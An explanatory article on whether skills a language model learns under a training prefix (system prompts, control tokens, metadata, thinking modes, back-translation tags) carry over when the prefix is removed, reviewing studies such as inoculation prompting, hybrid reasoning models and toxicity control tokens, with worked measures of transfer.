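# Does a skill learned under a prefix carry over to use without it?

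## Training with a prefix and using the model without it

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives high probability to a large body of example text. During training, they often put a *prefix* in front of each example, such as the web address the document came from, a tag marking the text as good or bad, or an instruction about how to answer. In most cases, the prefix is absent when people use the model.

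*Unprefixed use* means running the trained model without the training prefix, with either no prompt or an ordinary neutral one. A skill *transfers* if the model learned it with the prefix and still shows it without the prefix. Developers who pretrain on labelled web pages want everything to transfer, but those who train on flawed data under a prompt that requests the flaw do not want the flaw to transfer.

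### The stages of training

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens. Training minimises the *loss*, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave each one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token given probability 0.99 adds 0.01 nats to the loss, and a token given 0.01 adds 4.6.

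*Pretraining* runs this procedure over an enormous number of documents, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that follows a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. *Supervised fine-tuning* fixes this by training the model further, with the same loss, on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. It also uses a lower learning rate, which scales each change to the weights. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning.

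In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own responses instead of copying written ones. A scoring rule or a second model rates them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

The *system prompt* is a message that comes before the user's first message in a conversation with a chat model. Developers use it to give the model instructions or background such as the date. Many prefixes in this literature are one-sentence system prompts.

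Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute, so many experiments train a small add-on instead. This is usually *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each large one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a pair of rank 64 holds about 3% as many numbers as the original. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that fine-tuning data are tiny next to pretraining data, so it seems wasteful to use a full set of new weights to store what the model learns from them.

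### Why p(y | c, x) does not settle p(y | x)

Let c be the prefix, x the input and y the output. Training with a prefix raises p(y | c, x), the probability of the output given the prefix and the input. Performance without the prefix depends on p(y | x).

Training a model to produce y when given a prefix c followed by x does not determine what it will do when given x alone. If every training example carries the same c, then c adds no information within the data, and y follows x exactly as often as it follows c and x together. But a neural network is a function of its input, and "c followed by x" is a different input from "x". Training evaluates the function only on inputs that include c, and many settings of the weights give the same loss on those inputs but different outputs for x alone. Under one setting, the model produces y whatever comes before x; under another, it produces y only when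 c is present and otherwise behaves as it did before training. Which one a developer gets depends on the path that training takes from the starting weights, and can't be determined from the objective alone.

In real models, the skill often carries over only partly. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that a model pretrained with a web address in front of every document did worse without addresses than a model pretrained on plain text. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) call it *conditionalization* when a model shows a trait much more strongly in the presence of some pattern from training. A fixed prefix is such a pattern, even if its wording has nothing to do with the trait.

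*When Context Returns* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which a model is trained to do without a helpful context. The training is a form of *distillation*, which means training one model to match another's outputs. It doesn't constrain how the model behaves with the context, and putting the context back can then lower performance.

### Leaving the prefix out of the loss

Developers usually compute no loss on the prefix c. It still affects every probability in y, but training minimises the loss only over the tokens of y. The weights therefore change to make y more likely after c and x, not to make the model better at writing c. The gradient, which determines how each weight changes, passes back through the computation on c, so training can also change how the model processes the prefix.

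*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) defines learning with extra material in the context as training where each step gives the model the helpful text, then the input x, then the output y, and computes the loss only on y. Fine-tuning normally leaves the prompt out of the loss too. Gao and colleagues leave out their web addresses because, in early trials, training on those tokens slightly hurt later performance.

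Not all studies follow the convention of computing the loss only on responses. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) computed it on all tokens, including prompts. For *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a commercial fine-tuning service that trains only on responses. Grant and colleagues tested both methods and found that their main conclusions held, but with the loss on all tokens, a prompt that requested one trait suppressed the other traits in the same data more strongly. Two experiments with the same prefix and examples can therefore produce different results if they compute the loss on different tokens.

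### The small-loss principle

When the prefix already makes the output likely, the loss is small and training changes the weights little. For a single token, the gradient on the correct token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The size is 0.99 for a token at probability 0.01 and 0.01 for a token at probability 0.99.

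The same idea applies to whole responses. Let p₀ be the model before training and q the distribution of responses that the data favour. What training still has to supply, with the prefix in place, is

log q(y | x) − log p₀(y | c, x) = [log q(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)] − [log p₀(y | c, x) − log p₀(y | x)]

The first bracket is the change that training would need without a prefix. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is how much likelier the prefix makes y before any training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) derive essentially the same result for training on preferences between responses. They describe it as "explaining away", meaning that the update doesn't need to account for behaviour that the prompt already explains.

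*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) sketches an explanation that assumes the training signal has an optimum level for each trait, whatever the context. If an instruction already brings the untrained model to that level, the signal no longer encourages the trait. A good instruction therefore elicits the bad trait at about the level in the data and barely changes the good one. The explanation covers rewards as well as written examples. This makes sense because if every response the model samples shows the trait, the trait can't explain why some score higher than others.

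Before any training, Grant and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to score responses written in an "evil" persona. The average loss per response token was 3.703 nats with no added prompt, 3.358 with prompts requesting evil behaviour, and 3.831 with neutral prompts. Only the prompts requesting evil behaviour lowered the loss. The drop was only about 9%, presumably because a short prompt doesn't determine the exact wording of an answer, but it adds up to about 35 nats over a hundred tokens.

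In the same experiments, the researchers added an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training instead of using a prompt. The loss rose to 3.968 nats, but the model still acquired much less of the trait, so a lower loss cannot be the only way to keep a trait out. Loss reduction is still a plausible explanation of how prompts keep a trait out. Grant and colleagues call their finding consistent with that explanation but leave the full mechanism open.

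Information in a prefix follows a similar pattern. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on an artificial translation task with phrasebook excerpts in its context. The model stored a phrasebook rule in its weights only if removing that rule from the context raised the training loss. When a rule is always in the context, the model can keep the loss low without learning it.

### Information, skill and named behaviour

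The principle concerns how strongly training changes the weights. To predict what should carry over, we also need to separate the several things a prefixed example can teach. A toy dataset from Tan and colleagues contains all of them. They rewrote the answers to short English maths questions in capitalised Spanish, keeping them correct, and put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before each question. One item, which Riché and Warncke print in their replication, asks what percentage of the irrigation water on three farms goes to Farmer Bob. The answer, with working, is 36%. Here c is the system prompt, x is the question, and y is the full answer.

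Because y fixes both the language and the lettering, its loss splits exactly into three terms:

−log p(y | c, x) = −log p(Spanish | c, x) − log p(capitals | Spanish, c, x) − log p(these words | Spanish, capitals, c, x)

In a made-up example, the untrained model answers an English question in Spanish 0.1% of the time without the prefix and 99% of the time with it. The prefix then reduces the Spanish term of the loss from 6.9 nats to 0.01. The prefix does not mention capitals. If the model uses them 0.1% of the time with or without it, that term stays at 6.9 nats, and nearly all the training pressure to change style is toward using capitals.

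*The information in the prefix* is the rule that answers are in Spanish, which the model can't infer from an English question about irrigation. Since c states the rule every time, the model can read it there, so training does little to store it in the weights.

The model practises writing in capitals while the prefix c is present. It has to learn this skill from the answers, so its weights must change. The change may or may not show up without c, because all the practice took place with c in front.

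The behaviour named in the prefix is speaking Spanish. The model could already do this before training and does it when asked, so the training examples add little.

The prefix here is one short sentence that both gives information and names a behaviour, but the two are different. A model could have the rule in its weights and report it when asked which language it uses, yet not follow it. It could also answer in Spanish from habit, with no rule to report. The difference is greater in longer prefixes, such as the phrasebooks of Zhu and colleagues, which contain a lot of information but name no behaviour.

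The small-loss principle predicts that, without the prefix, the model will answer in English in capital letters. Tan and colleagues broadly found this, but when Riché and Warncke repeated the experiment, the fixed prompt held back the capitals as well as the Spanish. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) concludes that this kind of training makes a behaviour rarer by default but still possible to elicit. A model that answers in English by default can still write Spanish when asked.

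### Four ways of using a prefix

Most research on prefixes uses one of four methods, which differ in whether the prefix is meant to be present when the trained model is used.

- A *control token* is a reserved token that labels a property of the text after it, such as good or bad, and developers keep the favourable token in place when the model is in use.
- *Metadata conditioning* is pretraining on documents with their source, topic or quality score in front, and in the version of Gao and colleagues the label is optional in use, because the last tenth of training runs on plain documents.
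- *Context distillation*, as Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, define it, trains a student model that sees only x to match a teacher that sees c and x, so that the context can be absent in use.
- *Inoculation prompting* adds a training instruction that requests an unwanted behaviour found in the data, and developers remove the instruction before use.

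Context distillation trains the student without the prefix, so the loss acts directly on p(y | x) and the information in the prefix c has to go into the weights. This holds even when the teacher and student are the same model, as in the definition in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026). The other three methods put the prefix in front of the model being trained. This does little harm with control tokens, since the favourable token stays on when the model is used. Metadata conditioning ends with training on plain documents to make the skills available without labels. Inoculation prompting, in its basic form, has no such final stage. The model has to keep writing in capitals without the prefix but stop writing in Spanish, although the same sentence preceded both in training.

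## How to measure whether a skill survives a change of prompt

Suppose a trained model answers 80% of test questions correctly with its training prefix and 65% without it. The model may have been able to answer some of that 65% before training, so the two scores alone don't show how much of what it learned carried over. That also depends on how well the model scored before training, whether the skill was new to it, and whether its behaviour really changed when the prompt did.

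### The performance gap and the share of the gain

The *performance gap* is the share of trained performance that disappears when the prompt changes. Let A₁ be the trained model's score with the prefix and A₀ its score without it. Then

gap = (A₁ − A₀) / A₁

A gap of 0 means the model does equally well either way, and a gap of 1 means it can't do the task at all without the prefix. In the example, the gap is 15/80, or about 0.19.

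The *share of the gain carried over* also uses the scores from before training. Let B₁ and B₀ be the untrained model's scores with and without the prefix. Then

share = (A₀ − B₀) / (A₁ − B₁)

If a model scores 20% under either prompt before training, and 80% with the prefix and 65% without it afterward, then training added 60 points with the prefix and 45 points without it. So 75% of the gain carried over.

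Now suppose that nothing carries over, and the model falls back to 20% without the prefix. The share is 0, as it should be. The gap is 60/80, or 75%, although one might expect complete failure to read as 100%. The formula treats the 20% that the model could always do as if training had supplied it and the model had kept it. When both prompts start from the same score B, some algebra gives

gap = (1 − share) × (1 − B/A₁)

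The second factor is the gap that a total failure to transfer would produce. This gap shrinks as the starting score rises, so the same measured gap can reflect very different amounts of transfer on two tasks. The scores in this table are made up.

| Before training | After, with prefix | After, without prefix | Performance gap | Share of gain carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 65% | 19% | 81% |
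| 20% | 80% | 65% | 19% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 75% | 0% |
| 60% | 80% | 65% | 19% | 25% |
| 60% | 80% | 60% | 25% | 0% |

In the fourth row, three quarters of the gain is gone, even though a gap of 19% looks like good transfer. This can happen because even a model that knows nothing about a subject scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

The share becomes unstable when training adds little to the score. If training raises a score from 60% to 64%, an error of two points in the score without the prefix moves the share by 50 percentage points but the gap by only about three. It makes sense to report all the scores so that readers can compute both measures.

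### Learning a skill and eliciting an old one

A model's score before training can be well below what it is capable of, so training may *elicit* an existing ability instead of teaching a new one.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, from different stages of training, on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. The version with only pretraining solved 56% of the problems at the first attempt, while Olmo 3 Think, which was further trained to reason at length before answering, solved 93%. But with sixteen attempts per problem, every version solved 94–97% of them at least once, so most of the improvement was in reliability.

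Elicited skills make poor tests of transfer. If a model trained with a prefix on GSM8K still does well without the prefix, the lesson may have carried over. Or the ability may have come from pretraining, and almost any fine-tuning would have brought it out, for example by teaching the model to finish with a number in the expected format. With a skill that the model did not have before, this second explanation is gone, and any real improvement without the prefix has to come from the prefixed examples. (A low score stays ambiguous in both cases, since a model can have a skill and not show it.)

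It is easy to mistake one for the other in hybrid reasoning models, which have two modes. In *thinking mode*, the model writes a long chain of reasoning and then an answer. In *non-thinking mode*, the prompt ends with an empty reasoning block, and the model is supposed to answer directly. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, that block is a prefix of only four tokens, and switching modes means adding or removing it.

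Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on maths problems, always in non-thinking mode. They tested it on 90 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Accuracy in non-thinking mode rose from 17% to 43%, but the original model already scored 74% in thinking mode, so the gain may not be new skill. During training the answers also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the average number of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer.

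To find out where the gain came from, the researchers identified eight directions in each layer's activations that distinguish the original model's two modes. While the trained model was writing, they reset its activations along only those directions to the values the original model would have had on the same text. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9% in the same test, so the reset removed 75% of the gain. Resetting eight random directions removed none of it, and resetting the eight directions along which the activations vary most removed 22%. In the reverse experiment, the researchers gave the original model the trained model's values along the eight directions, which recovered half of the gain without any training.

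Zhu, Liu and colleagues also scaled up the change that training had made to the weights. Accuracy in non-thinking mode then rose as high as 72%, but it did not pass the original thinking mode's 74% at any setting they tried. Most of the apparent learning in non-thinking mode was therefore probably access to reasoning that the model already had, though about a quarter of the gain may be new skill.

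### Swapping the style of the answer

Researchers designed a 2026 experiment to address these problems. They chose tasks on which they expected the models to have little or no ability before training, and tested whether a skill learned while answering in one style would still appear when the models were prompted to use another. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller one from Meta. The results below are for gpt-oss-120b.

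There were three tasks:

- *Table lookup.* The system prompt contains two tables, one matching Greek letters to whole numbers and one matching whole numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model has to find their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and report the colour that matches the result. The instructions never mention the subtraction, so the model has to learn it from examples. The tables are new in every example, which rules out memorising the answers.
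- *Recent facts.* The model answers questions about events of 2024, from a set of 1,429. All of them fall after Llama's training data ends, but only about half fall after gpt-oss-120b's does.
- *Chess puzzles.* The model sees a position and the opponent's first move, and has to find the known best continuation.

The researchers combined these tasks with three pairs of styles. In the first pair, the model put its answer in either bold or plain text, which should have nothing to do with solving the problem. In the second, it either hedged before answering or sounded confident. In the third, it either reasoned step by step or gave only the answer, which might well affect whether the answer is right.

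Each training run taught two tasks at once in opposite styles, such as table lookup in bold and recent facts in plain text. The researchers then tested each task under both style instructions. A model asked to do table lookup in plain text had followed that instruction before, but only when answering questions about facts, so a low score can't come from an unfamiliar instruction. The test measures whether the model can combine a skill and a style that it learned separately.

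On the two easier tasks, the gap stayed small throughout training for instructions about bold or plain text and about hedging or confidence. The gap was slightly larger for table lookup than for recent facts. But when the model had learned recent facts with step-by-step reasoning, its gap under the instruction to answer directly kept growing during training, even though recalling a fact doesn't require reasoning. The researchers think the model had come to rely on the extra tokens.

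Chess had the largest gaps. They were substantial even between bold and plain text and between hedging and confidence, style changes that had produced almost no gap on table lookup. For roughly the first 5,000 training steps, the model's chess under the untrained style either stalled or improved more slowly than under the trained style. After that, its chess under the untrained style got worse and the gap widened sharply.

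There is only weak evidence that harder skills depend more on the prompt, or that longer training increases that dependence. Chess is harder than the other tasks, but its answers are also longer. The late widening appears to rest on a single pair of styles, hedging and confidence, because the chess results for bold and plain text cover only about 1,000 steps and there are almost none for reasoning and direct answers.

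### Adherence

The chess results end early because the model stopped following the swapped instruction. *Adherence* is the fraction of test answers in which the model adopts the style specified by the new prompt. The researchers checked bold text with a pattern-matching program and the other styles with a second language model. They dropped all results from the point where adherence fell below 50%.

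Low adherence to the swapped instruction makes transfer look better than it is. Suppose a model scores 80% in its trained style and 40% when it switches to the other style. If it ignores the swapped instruction half the time, its measured score is 60%, and the relative drop appears to be 25% instead of 50%. If it always ignores the instruction, the drop disappears, because both tests measure the same behaviour. Scoring only the answers that follow the instruction helps somewhat, but the model may follow it more often on easy questions, which would inflate the score.

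On the easier tasks, adherence fell below the cutoff only for the bold and plain text pair, so the near-complete transfer for that pair is weaker evidence than the result for hedging and confidence. In some runs adherence dropped to zero because the model had learned to associate the style with the task instead of the instruction, and it wrote in bold whenever it saw a lookup table. This is itself a failure for anyone hoping to switch a behaviour off by changing the prompt.

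The experiment is also limited because it used only supervised fine-tuning, while developers build much of current models' skill with reinforcement learning. In addition, gpt-oss-120b may already have known some of the answers about recent facts, so a small gap on those questions is weak evidence about transfer.

The experiment also replaced one instruction with another, whereas unprefixed use has no instruction. Either could be the harder test. A swapped instruction could disrupt the skill because it calls for something different from what the model practised. But that instruction at least appeared in training, and an empty or neutral prompt may not have. Control runs with irrelevant prompts are also needed to show whether a drop in score comes from the prompt's meaning.

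### From thinking to answering directly

Hybrid and reasoning models allow a similar test with much larger training runs. But a model in thinking mode can write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, and without them it would do worse on hard problems even if everything it learned were available in both modes. A gap between the modes therefore combines any failed transfer with the effect of losing that working.

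Karouzos and colleagues gave Olmo 3 Think an empty reasoning block, although its training had consisted largely of long reasoning (about 2.3 million worked examples, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning). Accuracy dropped by 8% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 18% on GSM8K, and by 32% on both geometry problems and the programming test HumanEval. The starting score is known for GSM8K, where the model still solved 75% or 76% of the problems, depending on whether the 18% is in percentage points or a proportion of that score. Its performance gap is 18–19%, almost the same as in the made-up example at the start. But the pretrained model already solved 56%, so only 51–55% of the gain carried over.

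A model given an empty reasoning block can still reason in the visible part of its answer. To measure how much this matters, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, trained copies of the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, on different data. One copy learned from 80,000 direct answers. Another learned from 80,000 examples, a mix of long reasoning and direct answers at a ratio of about five to four, each tagged with its mode. They tested both copies on MATH500, a set of competition problems, asking for direct answers.

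The copy with mixed training scored 77.4% and the other 53.1%, even though the mixed copy had seen fewer than half as many direct answers. The mixed copy seems to have kept thinking in its "direct" answers, so its higher score isn't good evidence of transfer from thinking to non-thinking mode. These answers averaged 2,971 tokens against 430, and across the whole test they contained 64,622 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the other copy's contained none. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, where the mixed copy's answers averaged only 854 tokens with a single such word, it scored 5% and the other copy 2.3%. So there was little sign of any benefit where the model really did answer directly, although both scores are so low that the comparison is weak.

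The same researchers found a training recipe that reduced the leaked reasoning. On MATH500, accuracy without thinking stayed at about 63% while the answers shrank from 1,086 to 586 tokens. But on science and maths questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, accuracy without thinking fell from 81.0% to 60.6% as the answers shrank from 2,014 to 957 tokens. An ordinary chat model of the same size scored 66.3%. Most of the apparent transfer on the MMLU questions seems to have come from reasoning that the model wrote in its answers instead of in its thinking section.

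Released models have the same problem. Wang and colleagues used another language model to check three Qwen3 models' non-thinking answers to maths and science questions, and it detected reasoning in 92–100% of them. If adherence means answering without reasoning, adherence was at most 8%, far below the cutoff in the style-swap experiment. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found longer answers and leftover reflective words in the non-thinking mode of released hybrids, and concluded that changes to training alone reduce the leakage but don't fully separate the modes.

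One way around this is to stop the model from reasoning before it acts. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to act in simulated households, run science experiments in a text world and call software functions. Every training example contained reasoning followed by an action. At test time, the researchers either let the model reason first or started its response with the tag that opens an action, so it had to act immediately.

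The scores with and without reasoning rose together. The model still did better when it reasoned first, but the advantage stayed about the same throughout training, including on tasks it had not seen. Each point gained with reasoning therefore came with about a point gained without it, so nearly all of the gain carried over. This is the clearest evidence of transfer from thinking to direct action, because the model could not have included its reasoning in the answer.

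This may not hold for other kinds of task. An agent's prompt includes the history of what it has done and seen, which often narrows down the next action. Liu and colleagues found that when the model chose an action, nearly 80% of its attention went to the prompt and the rest to its own reasoning. Training on the action therefore also strengthens the direct route from prompt to action. When they left the action out of the loss in 30% of examples, the advantage of reasoning first generally grew in the household and science tasks, as this explanation predicts. On short maths, medical and science questions, by contrast, direct and reasoned answers didn't agree more often as training went on.

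### From answering directly to thinking

Transfer can also run in the opposite direction. In *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on maths problems with an empty reasoning block, then tested them with normal thinking. The table gives the models' scores on the 2024 AIME problems and the two measures calculated from those scores.

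| Model | Trained mode (no thinking) | Untrained mode (thinking) | Performance gap | Share of gain carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% → 75.1% | 73.6% → 79.9% | −6% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% → 37.5% | 29.6% → 40.1% | −7% | 42% |

The performance gap is a poor measure of carry-over here. It is nearly the same for both models, and it is negative, which would mean that they do better outside the mode they trained in. This happens because thinking mode was far ahead before training began. It is more sensible to measure each mode from its own starting point. By that measure, the smaller model carried over about three times as large a share of its gain. Even this comparison isn't quite fair to Qwen3-4B, which already scored 73.6% and had little room to improve.

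These results also help distinguish learning a skill from eliciting one the model already had. Much of the 48-point rise in Qwen3-4B's non-thinking score could be the leakage that Zhu, Liu and colleagues found in a larger Qwen3 model. The 6-point rise in thinking mode can't be leakage, because the model has no stronger mode to draw on. It is also larger than the 2-point rise that Xu and colleagues got from training in thinking mode itself with the same amount of compute. Xu and colleagues suggest that the habit of checking one's work carries over. In both modes, the smaller model's proportion of checking steps fell and then rose during training.

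*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) provides similar evidence for training on human preferences. An 8-billion-parameter model got the best overall results on tests in thinking mode when half of each training batch was in non-thinking mode, outperforming a version trained only in thinking mode. The report attributes this to transfer between the modes, but the mixture could also have helped by making the training data more varied. Comparing final scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

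## Control tokens that stay on when the model is used

The simplest way to avoid a performance gap is to leave the training prefix in place, as developers do with control tokens. They score each document or sentence in the training data, put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it, and train the model on all the data with the usual loss. When the model is used, it generates text after the "good" token.

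The training data are a mixture of the two kinds of text:

p(text) = p(good) × p(text | good) + p(bad) × p(text | bad)

Ordinary pretraining fits p(text), so the model writes bad text about as often as it occurs in the data. Filtering removes the bad text, and the model learns p(text | good) from what remains. Control tokens are also meant to give p(text | good), but they let the model learn from the bad text too. An insulting forum post still contains grammar and facts. The hope is that the model learns these after the "bad" token and can use them after the "good" one.

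*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) relates its method to earlier work. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a language model released in 2019, on documents that each began with a code for a property such as the source. That year, reinforcement learning researchers also began to train models to predict actions from the reward that followed, so that a user could later ask for a high reward. The decision transformer (2021) did this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and QUARK (2022) used reward tokens to make language models less toxic. Google added control tokens for toxicity to a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2 (2023).

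### Learning from bad text

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. In their main experiment, the text came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a large public collection. A classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Based on these estimates, they put a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence, which worked substantially better than using one token per document.

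The classifier that had labelled the training data also scored 4,096 short texts sampled from each model. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with control tokens, a drop of 92%. The model with control tokens may have learned to produce some toxic text that the classifier misses, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of this size. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, the model with control tokens remained up to ten times less toxic than the ordinarily trained one after ten rounds, although its toxicity score was still rising.

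It is less certain whether the model made use of the bad text. The best comparison is with a model trained on filtered data, which repeated the remaining documents until it had seen the same number of tokens. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model with control tokens did slightly better than ordinary training, and the filtered model did worse. On GLUE, a set of language tasks where the model is fine-tuned for each one, the averages were 72.1 for ordinary training, 71.4 for control tokens and 71.0 for filtering. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

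In a separate experiment on Python code, "bad" meant that a line broke the language's style guide. The model with control tokens solved fewer HumanEval programming problems than the ordinary model, while the filtered model caught up with the ordinary model when it had 100 attempts per problem. So there is some evidence that the model learned useful things from bad prose, but little evidence that it learned useful things from badly formatted code.

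The "good" token came first in every test where the model had to write something, including those with hostile prompts. The experiment therefore measured whether learning from text labelled "bad" carries over to use with the "good" label, but not whether it carries over to use without a prefix.

There is reason to expect toxicity to return without the token. The researchers computed the loss on the control tokens as well as the text, so the model also learned how often each control token occurs. If the text started without a label, an ideal model would first write one, choosing "good" or "bad" in the same proportions as the training data, and then write text to match. Its output would follow the left side of the formula above and be as toxic as that of an ordinarily trained model. If the software blocked the labels, the model would have to write in a format that was very rare in its training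 data.

An appendix to the paper suggests that this format was a problem. When Korbak and colleagues left the token off a random 1% of sentences, the model's predictions fit text from GPT-3 slightly better, which was their measure of general capability, with a negligible increase in unwanted content. They conjecture that text without control tokens had become unfamiliar to the model because almost all its training text had them, and that a few unlabelled sentences helped. They did not test this explanation directly.

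But the model did not need a new token for every sentence. In the toxicity test, the software put "good" at the start of each sample and blocked both tokens after that. Average toxicity was still very low, even though any later sentences had no label. The earlier, harmless sentences probably helped keep it low.

### A token in front of useful facts

A control token can also affect how much a model stores. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on short invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. One eighth of the training tokens described a fixed set of people, each of whom appeared at least 100 times in varied wording. The other seven eighths were junk biographies from a pool of 100 million people, about whom the model could learn almost nothing.

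The facts about one person amount to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. If L is the model's total loss, in nats, on the tokens that state those facts, then

bits stored per person = 47.6 − L / ln 2

A model that has learned only how common each answer is scores 0, and one that recalls everything scores 47.6. Adding up these scores over all the useful people, with a similar term for their names, and dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity for useful facts. Without junk, the best models reached about 1 bit per parameter when each person appeared 100 times. The table compares capacity with junk to that figure.

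| Appearances of each useful person | Capacity with junk, no token | Capacity with junk and token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower | 2 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower | Same |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower | Not tested |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower | Not tested |

When each useful biography appeared 100 times, putting a special token in front of it raised the model's capacity from roughly 0.05 to 0.5 bits per parameter. The model started with no information that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend that developers put domain names such as wikipedia.org in front of pretraining documents, since a model could learn on its own which sites have useful text.

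However, these figures come from the loss on the training text, where the token is present, so they do not show that the model can recall the facts without it. The researchers did separately check the models trained without junk, by fine-tuning each one to answer questions about half of the people and then asking it about the other half. They describe no such check for the models trained with the token, and no test with the token removed.

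The result of that test is hard to predict. The person's name would still be there to prompt the right facts. But every biography without a token in this training set was junk, and a model can do no better on junk than guess according to base rates. A model that relied on the token might guess the same way about a useful person whose biography lacked it.

Developers can avoid this by putting the token in front of the junk instead. Allen-Zhu and Li report in a footnote that the result also holds in that case. The useful biographies then have no prefix in training, so there is no prefix to remove later. Allen-Zhu and Li consider this impractical for web data, because junk comes from too many sites to mark consistently. Marking is easy in machine translation, because developers know which examples they made themselves.

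### Tagged back-translation

A system that translates English into German learns from pairs of matching sentences, which are scarce. Developers make more pairs by *back-translation*. They run ordinary German text through a German-to-English system, then train the model with the machine-written English as input and the original German as output. This gives the model a lot of practice at producing real German, but it also learns from the quirks of machine-written English and may start to translate too literally.

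Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, put a reserved token in front of each machine-written input and left the human-made pairs untagged. Inputs in ordinary use have no tag either, so the scores directly measure performance without the prefix. The scores below are in BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference.

| Translation | Human-made pairs only | With untagged synthetic pairs | With tagged synthetic pairs |
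|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 32.05 | 33.12 | 34.83 |
| English to Romanian | 28.3 | 32.6 | 33.0 |
| English to French | 32.8 | 29.2 | 34.1 |

For German, Caswell and colleagues added 24 million synthetic pairs to about 5 million human-made ones. The synthetic pairs were the only new data, so the 2.8-point gain on input without the tag must come from tagged examples. For French, the synthetic pairs made translation worse until they were tagged, but the researchers ran each French setup only once and did not tune it. The Romanian advantage is uncertain because the untagged version was ahead by 1.1 points on the development set.

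They also tested one English–German model with and without the tag. It scored 33.24 on plain input and 30.30 with the tag, so the performance gap is negative. With the tag, the model copied 10.7% of its output unchanged from the English, up from 8.9% without it and close to the 11.4% in the synthetic data. It also answered in English more than twice as often. The model had therefore learned the flaws of the synthetic data, but it showed them mainly when the tag was present.

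Earlier researchers had found that synthetic pairs worked better when the machine-written input was scrambled by dropping words and changing their order, and they attributed this to greater variety. Caswell and colleagues argue that scrambling helped because it marked the input as synthetic. Scrambling alone scored 34.70, almost the same as the tag alone, and using both gave no further benefit. When the researchers scrambled the human-made pairs too, so that scrambling no longer distinguished the two kinds, the score fell to 32.07. Adding a tag to the synthetic pairs raised it to 33.53. This is good evidence that a model can treat any consistent feature of its training input as a prefix, whether or not the developers meant it as one.

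*Tagged Back-translation Revisited* (Marie, Rubino and Fujita, 2020) found that tagged synthetic data are much less useful than average scores suggest, at least for systems that already had millions of human-made pairs. People mostly want to translate original text, but many sentences in the standard tests are themselves translations, which tend to be simpler than original writing and resemble the machine-written input. The researchers therefore scored original and translated sentences separately, for German and French in both directions. On original text, untagged synthetic pairs lowered the score in every test set, by as much as 12.1 points. Tagging the pairs removed nearly all of this loss, but the scores stayed within 1.5 points of those without synthetic data. Most of the improvement was on translated text, where it reached 7 points.

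The transfer is clearer where human-made pairs are scarce. Marie and colleagues also trained systems on 200,000 human-made pairs and a million synthetic ones. Tagged synthetic pairs raised scores on original text by 2.8 to 12.7 points, again without the tag in use. Untagged synthetic pairs did about as well, so the researchers conclude that the tag matters little in this setting. This is also encouraging for transfer, because the models saw five tagged examples for every plain one and seem to have lost almost nothing by training with the tag and then working without it.

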